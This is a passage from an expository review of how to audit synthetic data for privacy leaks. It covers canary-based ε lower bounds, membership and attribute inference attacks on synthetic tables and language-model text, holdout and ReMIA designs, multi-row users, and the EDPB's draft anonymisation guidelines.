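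They also prove that, as the number of canaries grows, the lower bound approaches the true ε if and only if the number of canaries exposed to nearly the full extent that ε allows also keeps growing. This condition holds for procedures that treat each record separately, for example by adding noise to each one. It is not guaranteed to hold for a generator that learns from all its records together.

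To reduce the interference, Keinan and colleagues gave each canary its own coordinate of the model in one experiment with DP-SGD at ε = 2, so that no two canaries affected the same number. The average lower bound was 0.49. Putting eight canaries on each coordinate raised it to 0.62, because the gain from having more canaries outweighed the added interference. They also propose an adaptive audit, which tells the auditor the true answer after each guess. In the example of the rare diagnosis, an auditor who has learned the answers for nineteen of the canaries can work out the twentieth from the count. On a simplified, one-step version of DP-SGD, the adaptive audit gave higher bounds than the ordinary one.

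Another variant groups the canaries into sets and trains the model on one canary from each set, which the auditor then tries to identify. According to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), the variant's inventors showed that it gives better estimates than the original method.

### Choosing canaries for synthetic data

Steinke and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on how the auditor computes the scores, so it also covers an auditor who sees only synthetic rows. In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Desfontaines, Haney and Pujol describe applying the method to synthetic data generators. They had to decide what the attacker knows, which attack to run and, most importantly, which canaries to use.

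The simplest canaries are real records that the auditor sets aside at random, which measure the average risk to people in the data. Canaries from one group, such as an ethnic minority or the patients of one clinic, measure the risk to that group, which is usually higher if its members have unusual values. The auditor can also use knowledge of the dataset and the generator to design canaries that are as easy as possible to detect. This takes the most work but comes closest to measuring the risk to the most exposed person.

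Desfontaines and colleagues found that attacks were much more successful with designed canaries. When most of the records were alike, a canary with many unique values was easy to detect by its distance to the nearest synthetic rows. A canary with a value that no other record has can also reveal that a generator takes its list of possible values from the training data. Stadler and colleagues had found this weakness in two differentially private generators.

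Desfontaines and colleagues found a successful attack for every combination of generator and dataset they tried, even though the privacy scores in open-source packages, with default settings, very often indicated that the same generator was safe. Attacks with shadow models worked particularly well, but no attack was best for every combination. The researchers give no success rates, so the size of these leaks is unknown.

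If a hospital added 100 designed canaries to its 1,000 patients, about 50 invented people would be in the training data. The hospital would not want to publish synthetic data based on them, so it would have to train again without them. The audit would then apply to the training procedure but not to the exact file that the hospital releases. Too many similar canaries could also hide each other, as in the example of the rare diagnosis.

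When the auditor can't change the training data, Desfontaines and colleagues suggest using holdout data from the same population. The auditor mixes records from the training data and the holdout data, and has the attacker guess which are which. Desfontaines and colleagues found that being unable to design the records severely limited the attacks. Most of the successful ones exploited some peculiarity of the generator.

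### Canaries in synthetic text

In text, the best canaries for attacking a model can be useless for attacking its output. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B separately on movie reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences, and prompted each fine-tuned model to write synthetic texts of the same kind. They prepared 1,000 canaries and put about half of them into the training data, repeating each of those 12 times to strengthen the signal.

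Their best attack on the synthetic text uses a simple model that estimates how often one word follows another. The attacker trains it on the synthetic text and computes the probability it gives to the canary. As in the RMIA attack on classifiers, the attacker then divides this by the average probability from reference models, in this case four, trained with known canaries. The highest AUCs were 0.74 for the movie reviews, 0.68 for the news and 0.77 for the sentence pairs. An attacker who could query the adapted model itself reached AUCs between 0.89 and 0.999.

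The synthetic text contained almost no copied passages. On average, 29.6 different word pairs from a 50-word canary appeared in the synthetic movie reviews if the model had trained on that canary, and 28.0 if it had not. For eight-word sequences, the average was about 0.1 in both cases. The attack therefore detects slight changes in which words follow each other, which a search for copied sentences would miss.

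Researchers usually build canaries for language models from improbable text, such as random words. This improbability is measured as perplexity, which is high when each next word is hard for the model to predict. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that attacks on the model improve as perplexity rises. Attacks on synthetic text also improved at first, but then got worse, and at very high perplexity they did no better than guessing. A model may have memorised a string of random words but is unlikely to write them when asked for a movie review.

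They therefore tried canaries that begin like an ordinary text and end in improbable words. The ordinary beginning makes the model more likely to start writing something similar, and the improbable ending is easier to memorise. With overall perplexity held constant, the best such canaries for movie reviews had an AUC of 0.76, against 0.67 for canaries without an ordinary beginning and 0.74 for wholly ordinary text. For news, the figures were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68. The gains were small, and at a false positive rate of 1% the mixed canaries were not the best on either dataset.

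Even good canaries had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model. Real records often appear only once, so these AUCs probably overstate the risk to a typical person whose text is in the training data.

### Matches that would have appeared anyway

When an auditor searches synthetic text for real people's details, some matches are accidental. A model that has learned how phone numbers look will sometimes produce one that belongs to somebody. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how often this happens. They randomly assign each record to a training half or a holdout half, and generate synthetic text from the training half only. They then look for details, such as a phone number, that belong to a single record and reappear in the synthetic text. They call a match with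 a holdout record a phantom disclosure, because the generator never saw that record.

One of their datasets consists of fictitious financial documents with invented personal details. They trained Gemma, a small language model from Google, on half of it and had the model write 100,000 synthetic documents. Google's software for detecting personal data found 763 details in them that belonged to exactly one original record. Of these, 492 matched records in the training half and 271 matched records in the holdout half.

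The phantoms are 36% of all the matches, but this understates how many matches are due to chance. The two halves are about the same size, so the training half would probably also have had about 271 matches if the model had never seen it. Training therefore probably caused only about 220 of its 492 matches, and the rest were accidental. Software wrote all of these documents, so the share of accidental matches could be quite different for real ones.

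Amin and colleagues give three reasons for phantoms. The model may have learned a general pattern, such as a common area code. It may have learned the format before it was trained on the data, as most language models have with phone numbers. Or the holdout records may have been on the web when the developer first trained the model. The auditor doesn't need to know which reason applies, because the holdout half measures their combined effect. A phantom can still harm someone, since a real phone number in a published file may lead to unwanted calls however it got there.

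To decide whether the excess could be chance, they use two tests. The Feature Match Test counts matching details. Let dᵢ be the number of record i's unique details that appear in the synthetic text, ℓ the total number of such details, and T the number that belong to the training half. If the generator learned nothing from its data, each record's coin flip has no connection with its matches, and T should be about ℓ/2. The test rejects this explanation at the 5% level if

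T ≥ ℓ/2 + √(½ × Σ dᵢ² × ln 20).

The formula uses squares because a single coin flip assigns all of a record's details to the same side. If one document contributes ten matches, they all fall into the training half together or not at all, so they provide much less evidence than ten matches from ten documents. For the financial documents, ℓ/2 is 381.5 and the square root is about 42, which gives a threshold of about 423, well below the observed 492.

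The same numbers give a lower bound on ε. Subtracting the margin of 42 from 492 and dividing by 763 gives 0.59, so at least 59% of the matches belong to the training half after allowing for chance. By the argument of Steinke and colleagues, ε is then at least ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. (The counts of copied word sequences for the same model are harder to use. The training half has 58% of those matches, which is not enough to support the lower bound of 83% that Amin and colleagues report.)

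The User Match Test instead guesses whether each person's record was in the training data. It scores every record, for example by counting how many of its unique details appear in the synthetic text or by measuring how close its meaning is to the nearest synthetic document. It then flags the records that score above a threshold and calculates the share of them that belong to the training half. If ε-differential privacy holds and a fair coin decided which records were used for training, that share should not exceed e^ε / (e^ε + 1) by more than chance allows.

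The bound depends heavily on what the auditor looks for. In another experiment, Amin and colleagues asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite each document without repeating its sentences or including personal data. The table shows the lower bounds on ε from the User Match Test.

| Source texts | Personal details | Copied word sequences | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times comments | 0 | 0.65 | 5.28 |
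| Tweets | 0 | 1.29 | 5.01 |
| Job postings | 2.30 | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Financial documents | 0 | 2.04 | 0.25 |

The high values in the last column are unsurprising because a rewritten comment is supposed to mean the same as the original. But checking the rewritten comments only for personal details would have revealed no evidence of a leak, and checking the financial documents only for meaning would have revealed very little.

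This approach needs no canaries or reference models, and it can use a random split that the data holder has already made for other reasons. On text from models trained further on the data, its AUC was higher than that of the canary attack of Meeus and colleagues for the financial documents (0.63 against 0.48) but lower for a set of fictitious personal profiles (0.50 against 0.56).

### Two training sets that serve as each other's control

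A small hospital has few records to spare for a holdout set. If it sets aside half of its 1,000 patients, it audits a generator trained on the other 500, which will usually leak more than one trained on all 1,000. In *ReMIA*, Scassola and colleagues propose a method that wastes fewer records by training the generator twice and trying to infer which of the two runs a record belonged to.

1. The auditor splits the 1,000 patients at random into two target groups of 200 and a shared group of 600.
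2. The auditor trains one generator on the first target group plus the shared group, and a second on the other target group plus the shared group. Each trains on 800 patients.
3. Each generator produces 800 synthetic rows.
4. The auditor trains a classifier to tell the first synthetic dataset from the second.
5. The auditor gives the classifier the 400 real target records, which it has never seen, and asks which training set each one came from.

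The score is the AUC of those answers, so 0.5 means the synthetic data contains nothing this classifier can use. Each target group acts as the control for the other. The 600 shared patients can't help tell the datasets apart, but they let both generators train on a realistic amount of data.

The classifier has to overfit for this to work, because the two synthetic datasets describe the same population and have almost no general differences to learn. Scassola and colleagues therefore keep training until it separates the synthetic rows almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.99), by which point it has memorised where each dataset's rows lie. If the first generator made near-copies of some of its patients, those patients will lie close to rows the classifier has memorised as belonging to the first dataset. Stopping at whichever point gives the best result on the target records would exaggerate the leak.

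They tested the method with generators trained on 1,000 records, mostly without a shared group, and found nearly the same ranking when half of each training set was shared. They did not test a shared group as large as the 600 records in this example. With only 400 targets, chance moves the AUC by about 0.03, so a score of 0.54 would be weak evidence that the attack beats guessing.

Scassola and colleagues tested whether the score agrees with established attacks by comparing the rankings across eleven generator settings and three datasets. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.91 with DOMIAS. It was 0.64 with a shadow-generator attack on a typical record. With the same attack on the record farthest from its neighbours, it was 0.17, too low to distinguish from no relationship. The shadow attacks covered only seven of the generator settings because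 they require so much computation.

| Generator and dataset | ReMIA | Shadow attack, typical record | Shadow attack, most isolated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet, Adult | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Synthpop, Adult | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| CTGAN, California housing | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Aindo's generator, California housing | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The last row covers a product made by Scassola and colleagues' employer. It would look safe on ReMIA alone, but the stronger attack reached an AUC of 0.88 on the most isolated record, a figure based on one run and one record. The shadow attack on the typical record also missed the leak, and its ranking was unrelated to the one for isolated records. The problem therefore lies more in using any average to judge the risk to outliers than in ReMIA itself.

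ReMIA needs two training runs and less than half a minute for its classifier, while the shadow attack used 1,200 training runs for each record. Scassola and colleagues count a risk as detected if the score is above 0.5 in all four repetitions. By that standard, ReMIA detected a risk in 24 of the 33 combinations of generator and dataset, and a distance check detected a risk in 3 of them. A harmless generator would meet the standard about once in 16 times, so around two of the 33 would be expected to do so by chance.

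No real attacker would receive two synthetic datasets and a list of people who must each belong to one of them. Scassola and colleagues accept this unrealistic setup because the test takes little computation. The score is best read as a measure of how much a generator reveals about its typical training records, not as the success rate of an attack that somebody could carry out on the published file.

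### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack shows that the generator leaks at least as much as the attack reveals. A failed attack may mean that the generator is safe, but it may also mean that the attack was weak or that the auditor tested the wrong records or too few of them. All the methods in this section give only a lower bound on the risk, which more tests can raise but can't turn into an upper bound.

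The number of guesses limits how large an ε an auditor can prove, even if every guess is correct.

| Guesses, all correct | Highest ε the auditor can prove, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |

This problem affected Amin and colleagues' audit of differentially private text. They trained the same model on the financial documents with DP-SGD at ε = 10 and found 26 matches for personal details, 15 from the training half and 11 from the holdout half. All their lower bounds on ε were zero, and they take this as confirmation of the formal guarantee. The result is compatible with the guarantee, but even if all 26 matches had come from the training half, the Feature Match Test would have given a bound of only about 1.2. It could not have distinguished a model with ε = 10 from one with ε = 2, or detected a faulty implementation with ε = 20. The drop from 763 matches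 to 26 is better evidence that DP-SGD helped, although a less accurate model would also produce fewer matches.

Meeus and colleagues got a similar result. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the AUC of their attack on synthetic text fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, and a classifier trained on the movie reviews was as accurate as before. But they tested this with the improbable canaries that leave weak traces in synthetic text. Without differential privacy, the same canaries had given AUCs of 0.62, 0.65 and 0.53, so the attack on the sentence pairs was already close to chance.

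Amin and colleagues argue that a null result is informative if the auditor has looked for the kinds of leak that matter in practice and found few concrete disclosures. This seems right when the auditor knows in advance which leaks to fear. A hospital that mainly fears publishing a patient's phone number, for example, can learn a good deal from a search that finds none. But the rewritten comments show how a search for one kind of leak can miss another. Desfontaines and colleagues are more sceptical, and say that a score of "low privacy risk" is hard to interpret because it may only reflect a poor measurement.

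If an attack fails, planted leaks can show which leaks it would have caught, as they can for a distance check. Scassola and colleagues used the same kind of fake release as Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, in which a known share p of the rows are copies of training records. The best possible attack on such a release is right (1 + p)/2 of the time, because it recognises the copied records and guesses about the others. ReMIA's scores were close to this maximum, so it misses little of that kind of leak. However, copied rows are the easiest leak to detect, and planting a rare value that only one patient has would be a harder test.

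Only a proof can provide an upper limit on ε. If a model has a proven ε of 1 and an audited lower bound of 0.7, its true ε lies between the two, as long as the software does what the proof assumes. Most generators have no such proof, and their true ε may well be infinite. CTGAN, for example, produced the country of one person in the Adult data only when that person's record was in the training set. An audit of such a generator might report a lower bound of 0.5, but the true ε could be much larger.

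## What membership does and does not say about privacy

How much a membership attack matters depends on what membership reveals about a person. Membership in a study of HIV patients reveals a diagnosis, but if a census reached nearly everybody, an attacker could guess without seeing any data that a given person was in it.

### What the attacker learns

The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues found that researchers often use the HIV example to justify their tests but don't measure the risk it describes. In most tests, they draw both members and non-members from the population that the training data came from. For an HIV study, that population is people with HIV, so the attacker already knows every target's diagnosis and learns only who took part. An attacker who wants to learn a diagnosis has to test people with and without HIV, and the same attack may perform very differently on that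 group.

Suppose a city has 400,000 residents. Of these, 2,000 have HIV, and 500 of those 2,000 are in the study. An attack flags 10% of the study's members and 1% of everyone else.

| People the attacker tests | Members flagged | Others with HIV flagged | People without HIV flagged | Share of flagged people in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 residents with HIV | 50 | 15 | 0 | 77% |
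| All 400,000 residents | 50 | 15 | 3,980 | 1.2% |

In the second case, 65 of the 4,045 flagged people have HIV, so a flag raises the chance that a person has HIV from 0.5% to 1.6%. A real attack might do much better if it rarely flags people without HIV, for example because the study's participants also differ from other residents in age or medication. Evaluators can't measure how often it flags people without HIV if they test it only on people who have it. The panel therefore recommends, with a median score of 4 out of 5, that evaluators measure membership only when the attacker would learn something new about targets from the same population as the training data.

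Learning that someone is in a near-complete census reveals little about them. If 97% of residents are in it, an attacker who guesses that everyone is a member is right 97% of the time. An attack would be informative only if it showed that someone was missing, perhaps because they avoided the census. But the census may record a person's religion or health, which the neighbours don't know, and synthetic census data could leak those values even though membership is harmless.

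### Why a limit on membership limits the rest

There is a good argument for measuring membership even in the census. An attacker who recovers a woman's religion from the traces her record left in the synthetic data has also learned that her record was in the original data. An attacker who cannot detect her record therefore cannot extract anything from it either.

The argument works for a guarantee that covers every possible attack. Differential privacy is one, and it still applies if the record that replaces hers is identical except for the religion. Suppose the attacker knows the whole dataset except for one of her values, which has k equally likely possibilities. The attacker can guess any particular value at most e^ε times as often when it is the true one as when another value is true. Ignoring δ, it follows that the chance of a correct guess is at most

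e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

| ε | Limit for a yes/no value | Limit for a value with 1,000 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guessing) | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 96% |

The last column also covers a simple form of reconstruction, in which the attacker has to pick the right version of her whole record from 1,000 equally likely ones.

The guarantee rules out very little at ε = 10, and Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) note that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20. They nevertheless conclude that differential privacy, properly applied, can make synthetic data anonymous. The panel recommended (median score 5) that evaluators still test for membership and attribute disclosure unless ε is close to 0. The table suggests that the panel is right for larger values of ε, where the guarantee alone can't show that the data are anonymous.

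A failed membership attack does not limit what an attacker could learn about the training data, because a different attack might succeed. Suppose a generator reproduces the average of every column and occasionally also emits a near-copy of a training row. An evaluator who tests for membership by comparing column averages will find nothing. Another attacker looks for a synthetic row with the target's age, postcode and occupation, and reads her diagnosis from it. Looking for such a row would also have worked as a membership attack, but the evaluator didn't try it.

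### Predicting an illness from population patterns

In attribute inference, the attacker usually trains a model on the synthetic data to predict an unknown column, such as diagnosis, from columns that are easier to find out, such as age, sex and postcode. An accurate prediction is not in itself a leak. If the synthetic data preserves the link between smoking and lung disease, the kind of link that makes it useful to researchers, an attacker can predict a smoker's illness fairly well even if her record was not in the original data.

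The hospital can separate inference from population patterns from a leak by making the same predictions for patients it kept out of the training data. Suppose the predictions are right for 64% of members and 60% of non-members. Knowledge of the population is enough to be right 60% of the time, so only the other 4 points come from being in the data. The panel endorsed this non-member baseline with a median score of 5. Computing the baseline takes much less computation than retraining the generator with and without each person.

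The 4-point difference is also a membership advantage. An attacker who already knows a patient's diagnosis can guess that the patient was in the training data whenever the prediction is right, for a true positive rate of 64% and a false positive rate of 60%. Yeom and colleagues' simplest attack on classifiers worked the same way. Attribute inference with a non-member baseline is therefore a kind of membership test, although it measures the leak in terms that matter more to patients. Because the 4 points are an average, the synthetic data could still reveal some patients' diagnoses with certainty.

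The panel adds that the gap between members and non-members matters only if the predictions are also accurate in absolute terms. An AUC of 0.9 for members and 0.6 for non-members would suggest a disclosure. AUCs of 0.4 and 0.1 have the same gap, but the panel says there is no disclosure because both are worse than guessing. That example is doubtful, since an attacker who noticed that the predictions were reliably wrong could reverse them. The panel's point still holds for predictions that are barely better than chance.

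*A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022) presents Anonymeter, software that runs each attack on the training records and on a control group, and compares the results with random guessing. The control group shows how much of the attacker's success comes from general patterns. An attack that does no better than random guessing is too weak for its result to be informative.

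The result also depends on which columns the attacker knows. In the panel's simulations, the measured membership risk fell on average as the number of known columns rose, probably because extra columns make it harder to find a close match. Assuming that the attacker knows every column may therefore understate the risk. The panel recommends choosing the columns that an attacker could plausibly know, and stating the choice.

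### Harm to people outside the data

The panel holds that a correct prediction about a stranger discloses nothing about her, and that penalising such predictions requires a broader ethical framework than privacy metrics offer (median score 5). If such predictions counted as disclosures, every useful medical finding would violate privacy. The hospital also couldn't protect the stranger by removing her record, since it never had one.

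Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes argue in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that synthetic data can harm people whose data was never used to make it. In one example, a company makes synthetic data from information about its users' sexual orientation. The synthetic data preserves the statistical links between orientation and behaviour, so the company can use it to infer the orientation of people who were not in the original data, which may expose them to harassment or discrimination. If the generator also distorts what it learned about a small group, the inferences may be wrong as well as intrusive. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes want privacy law to consider risks to individuals and groups, and to depend less on whether the data identifies someone.

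The panel doesn't deny that such harm happens, so the dispute is mostly about who should prevent it and how. A non-member baseline subtracts the accuracy that could hurt people outside the training data, so a release with a perfect score can be as useful for discrimination as one that leaks. Differential privacy doesn't remove the problem, because it is meant to preserve population patterns. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that the noise it adds tends to distort small groups most, so protecting their members may make inferences about the group less accurate. A hospital that worries about group harm has to decide which columns and patterns to publish, and a membership score doesn't help it decide.

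### One person, many rows

Most of the tests so far assumed one row per person, but a bank customer may have hundreds of transactions and a patient may have several admissions. In *Finding Connections*, Ward and colleagues distinguish privacy for a row from privacy for a user. If the data holder put all of each customer's rows either in the training set or outside it, an attacker who establishes that one of a customer's transactions was in the training set learns that the rest were too, so her privacy is no better than that of her most exposed row.

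The MIDST competition left open whether linked tables are safer than single ones or whether attackers had not yet learned to use the links. Ward and colleagues' attack, MT-MIA, suggests that the links can help attackers. It uses a graph neural network, which combines information from connected records, to summarise each person and all their rows as one list of numbers. The attacker trains this network on the synthetic data alone. A person whose summary is very close to a synthetic person's is more likely to be a member.

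Ward and colleagues tested three generators, each trained on 1,000 people from each of three datasets, with an equal number of non-members for comparison. The table gives the share of members found with no false positives. The first figure in each cell is for the best of three attacks that used only a person's main row, and the second is for MT-MIA.

| Generator | California census | Airbnb | Airline customers |
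|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM | 0% and 7% | 0% and 1% | 7% and 17% |
| RelDiff | 0% and 15% | 0% and 3% | 0% and 0% |
| RealTabFormer | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 1% and 1% |

For RelDiff on the census data, an auditor who used only the main rows would have found nobody, while MT-MIA identified about 150 of the 1,000 people. MT-MIA's AUC was slightly lower than that of the best single-row attack (0.64 against 0.67), so comparing AUCs would have favoured the weaker audit. RealTabFormer reproduced the links between tables poorly, which probably left little for MT-MIA to detect. The single-row attacks were at a disadvantage because Ward and colleagues didn't give them simple summaries of the other rows, such as the number of transactions.

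The most dramatic result for MT-MIA is less informative. In a constructed example where every member had 100 transactions and every non-member had one, MT-MIA reached an AUC of 0.999, while the single-row attacks did no better than guessing. But the members and non-members came from different populations, so an attacker could tell them apart even if the generator had memorised nobody.

A differential privacy guarantee must also state the unit it protects. If a generator guarantees ε = 0.1 for each transaction, a customer with 100 transactions may have a guarantee of only ε = 10. A hospital should check whether the ε that its supplier quotes applies to an admission or to a patient. It should also split its data by patient before an audit. If one of a patient's admissions is in the training data and another is in the holdout data, the control group includes a patient the generator was trained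 on, and the audit will tend to understate the leak.

### The legal tests for anonymity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so a hospital has much more freedom with its synthetic data if that data counts as anonymous. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, named three risks that anonymisation has to address. The UK regulator uses the same three and asks whether a competent and motivated intruder could exploit them. Ganev and De Cristofaro matched each risk to a type of attack, and Giomi and colleagues designed a separate test for each.

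| Risk | What the attacker does | Ganev and De Cristofaro's test | Anonymeter's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Isolates one person's record | Differencing attack, which checks whether adding one record changes the model's behaviour | Finding a combination of values that only one real record has |
| Linkability | Connects records of the same person | Membership inference | Matching records that belong to the same person |
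| Inference | Deduces an unknown value | Attribute inference | Predicting the value and comparing with a control group |

They disagree about linkability. Giomi and colleagues object that a membership game measures it only indirectly. In their own test, linkability was the lowest of the three risks on every dataset, which they take as evidence that synthesis breaks the connection between real and synthetic rows. Ganev and De Cristofaro reply that the test barely reacts even to generators that are clearly not private. If so, the low scores may reflect a weak attack. But membership is also an imperfect substitute, since it connects a person to a dataset, while the legal risk is about connecting records to each other. Ganev and De Cristofaro themselves call it a proxy. Both sides also have commercial ties. Three of the four people who wrote the Anonymeter paper worked for Statice, a synthetic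 data vendor, and Ganev works for SAS, which sells similar software.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which took over from the working party, has drafted an update, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a person is identifiable if somebody, using means they are reasonably likely to use, can distinguish that person from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. By that standard, membership in an HIV study looks like identifying information, but membership in a complete census does not. The draft renames the criteria No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. It defines a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual, which favours testing all of a patient's data together over testing single admissions. Data that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous, while data that fails one needs further analysis and may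 still be anonymous.

In the draft, the EDPB also asks whether an attack gives answers precise and reliable enough to allow different treatment. The share of accusations that are correct at a realistic base rate is a much closer measure of this than AUC, which gives little information about it.

The same data can also be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. In one of the draft's examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not by themselves identify anyone. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them, even if the hospital could identify every patient. A file on a public website has to meet a higher standard. The EDPB cites a court case in which the judges considered what investigative journalists could work out from a press release, since it was meant for journalists.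 By the same reasoning, if the hospital published a file, it would presumably have to consider skilled attackers with auxiliary data. The draft also allows a simpler assessment that ignores these differences, though it sometimes treats anonymous data as personal.

The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and closed the public consultation on 30 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Once final, the guidelines will replace the 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB does not expect organisations to redo assessments they made under the old opinion, but it considers periodic reassessment good practice.

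### Stating what a privacy claim covers

A hospital that calls its synthetic data private could mean several things. Zhao and colleagues argue that a claim of privacy needs support, and that generating the data does not provide it. They ran a keyword search on about 18,200 papers accepted by ICML, NeurIPS and ACL in 2024 and 2025. At all three conferences, a substantial share of the papers that used synthetic data contained privacy language but did not mention a formal guarantee or a privacy attack.

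The method can both undercount and overcount unsupported privacy claims. It misses some because it treats words such as "epsilon" and "delta" as evidence of a formal guarantee, although many papers use them for other things. It can also count papers that mention confidentiality without claiming that their synthetic data protects anyone. Zhao and colleagues attribute the nearly universal privacy language at NeurIPS mostly to mandatory ethics and reproducibility statements, so the figures for that conference are weak evidence of how many papers make privacy claims. They also found that none of the three conferences tells authors how to support a privacy claim about synthetic data. This finding is easier to check and probably explains part of the pattern.

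They propose that authors first say what the synthetic data is for. If it only reduces the number of people who handle real records, they need no further justification. If it is supposed to protect privacy, they should state the attacker they have in mind and the risks that the claim covers and leaves out, and give at least one piece of evidence. The hospital might say that its claim concerns an attacker who has the published file and records of similar patients but cannot query the generator. It would add that the claim covers membership and diagnosis for each patient but not harm to groups, and then report its attacks on the most exposed patients and on a random sample.

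Some would reply that synthetic data is plainly safer than real data and that a clean test result is often the best evidence available. Zhao and colleagues accept that such results are informative but object to treating them as conclusive. Their own standard is easy to meet. A guarantee with ε = 20 or a weak attack on ten random patients would count as evidence, though readers could at least see how weak it was.
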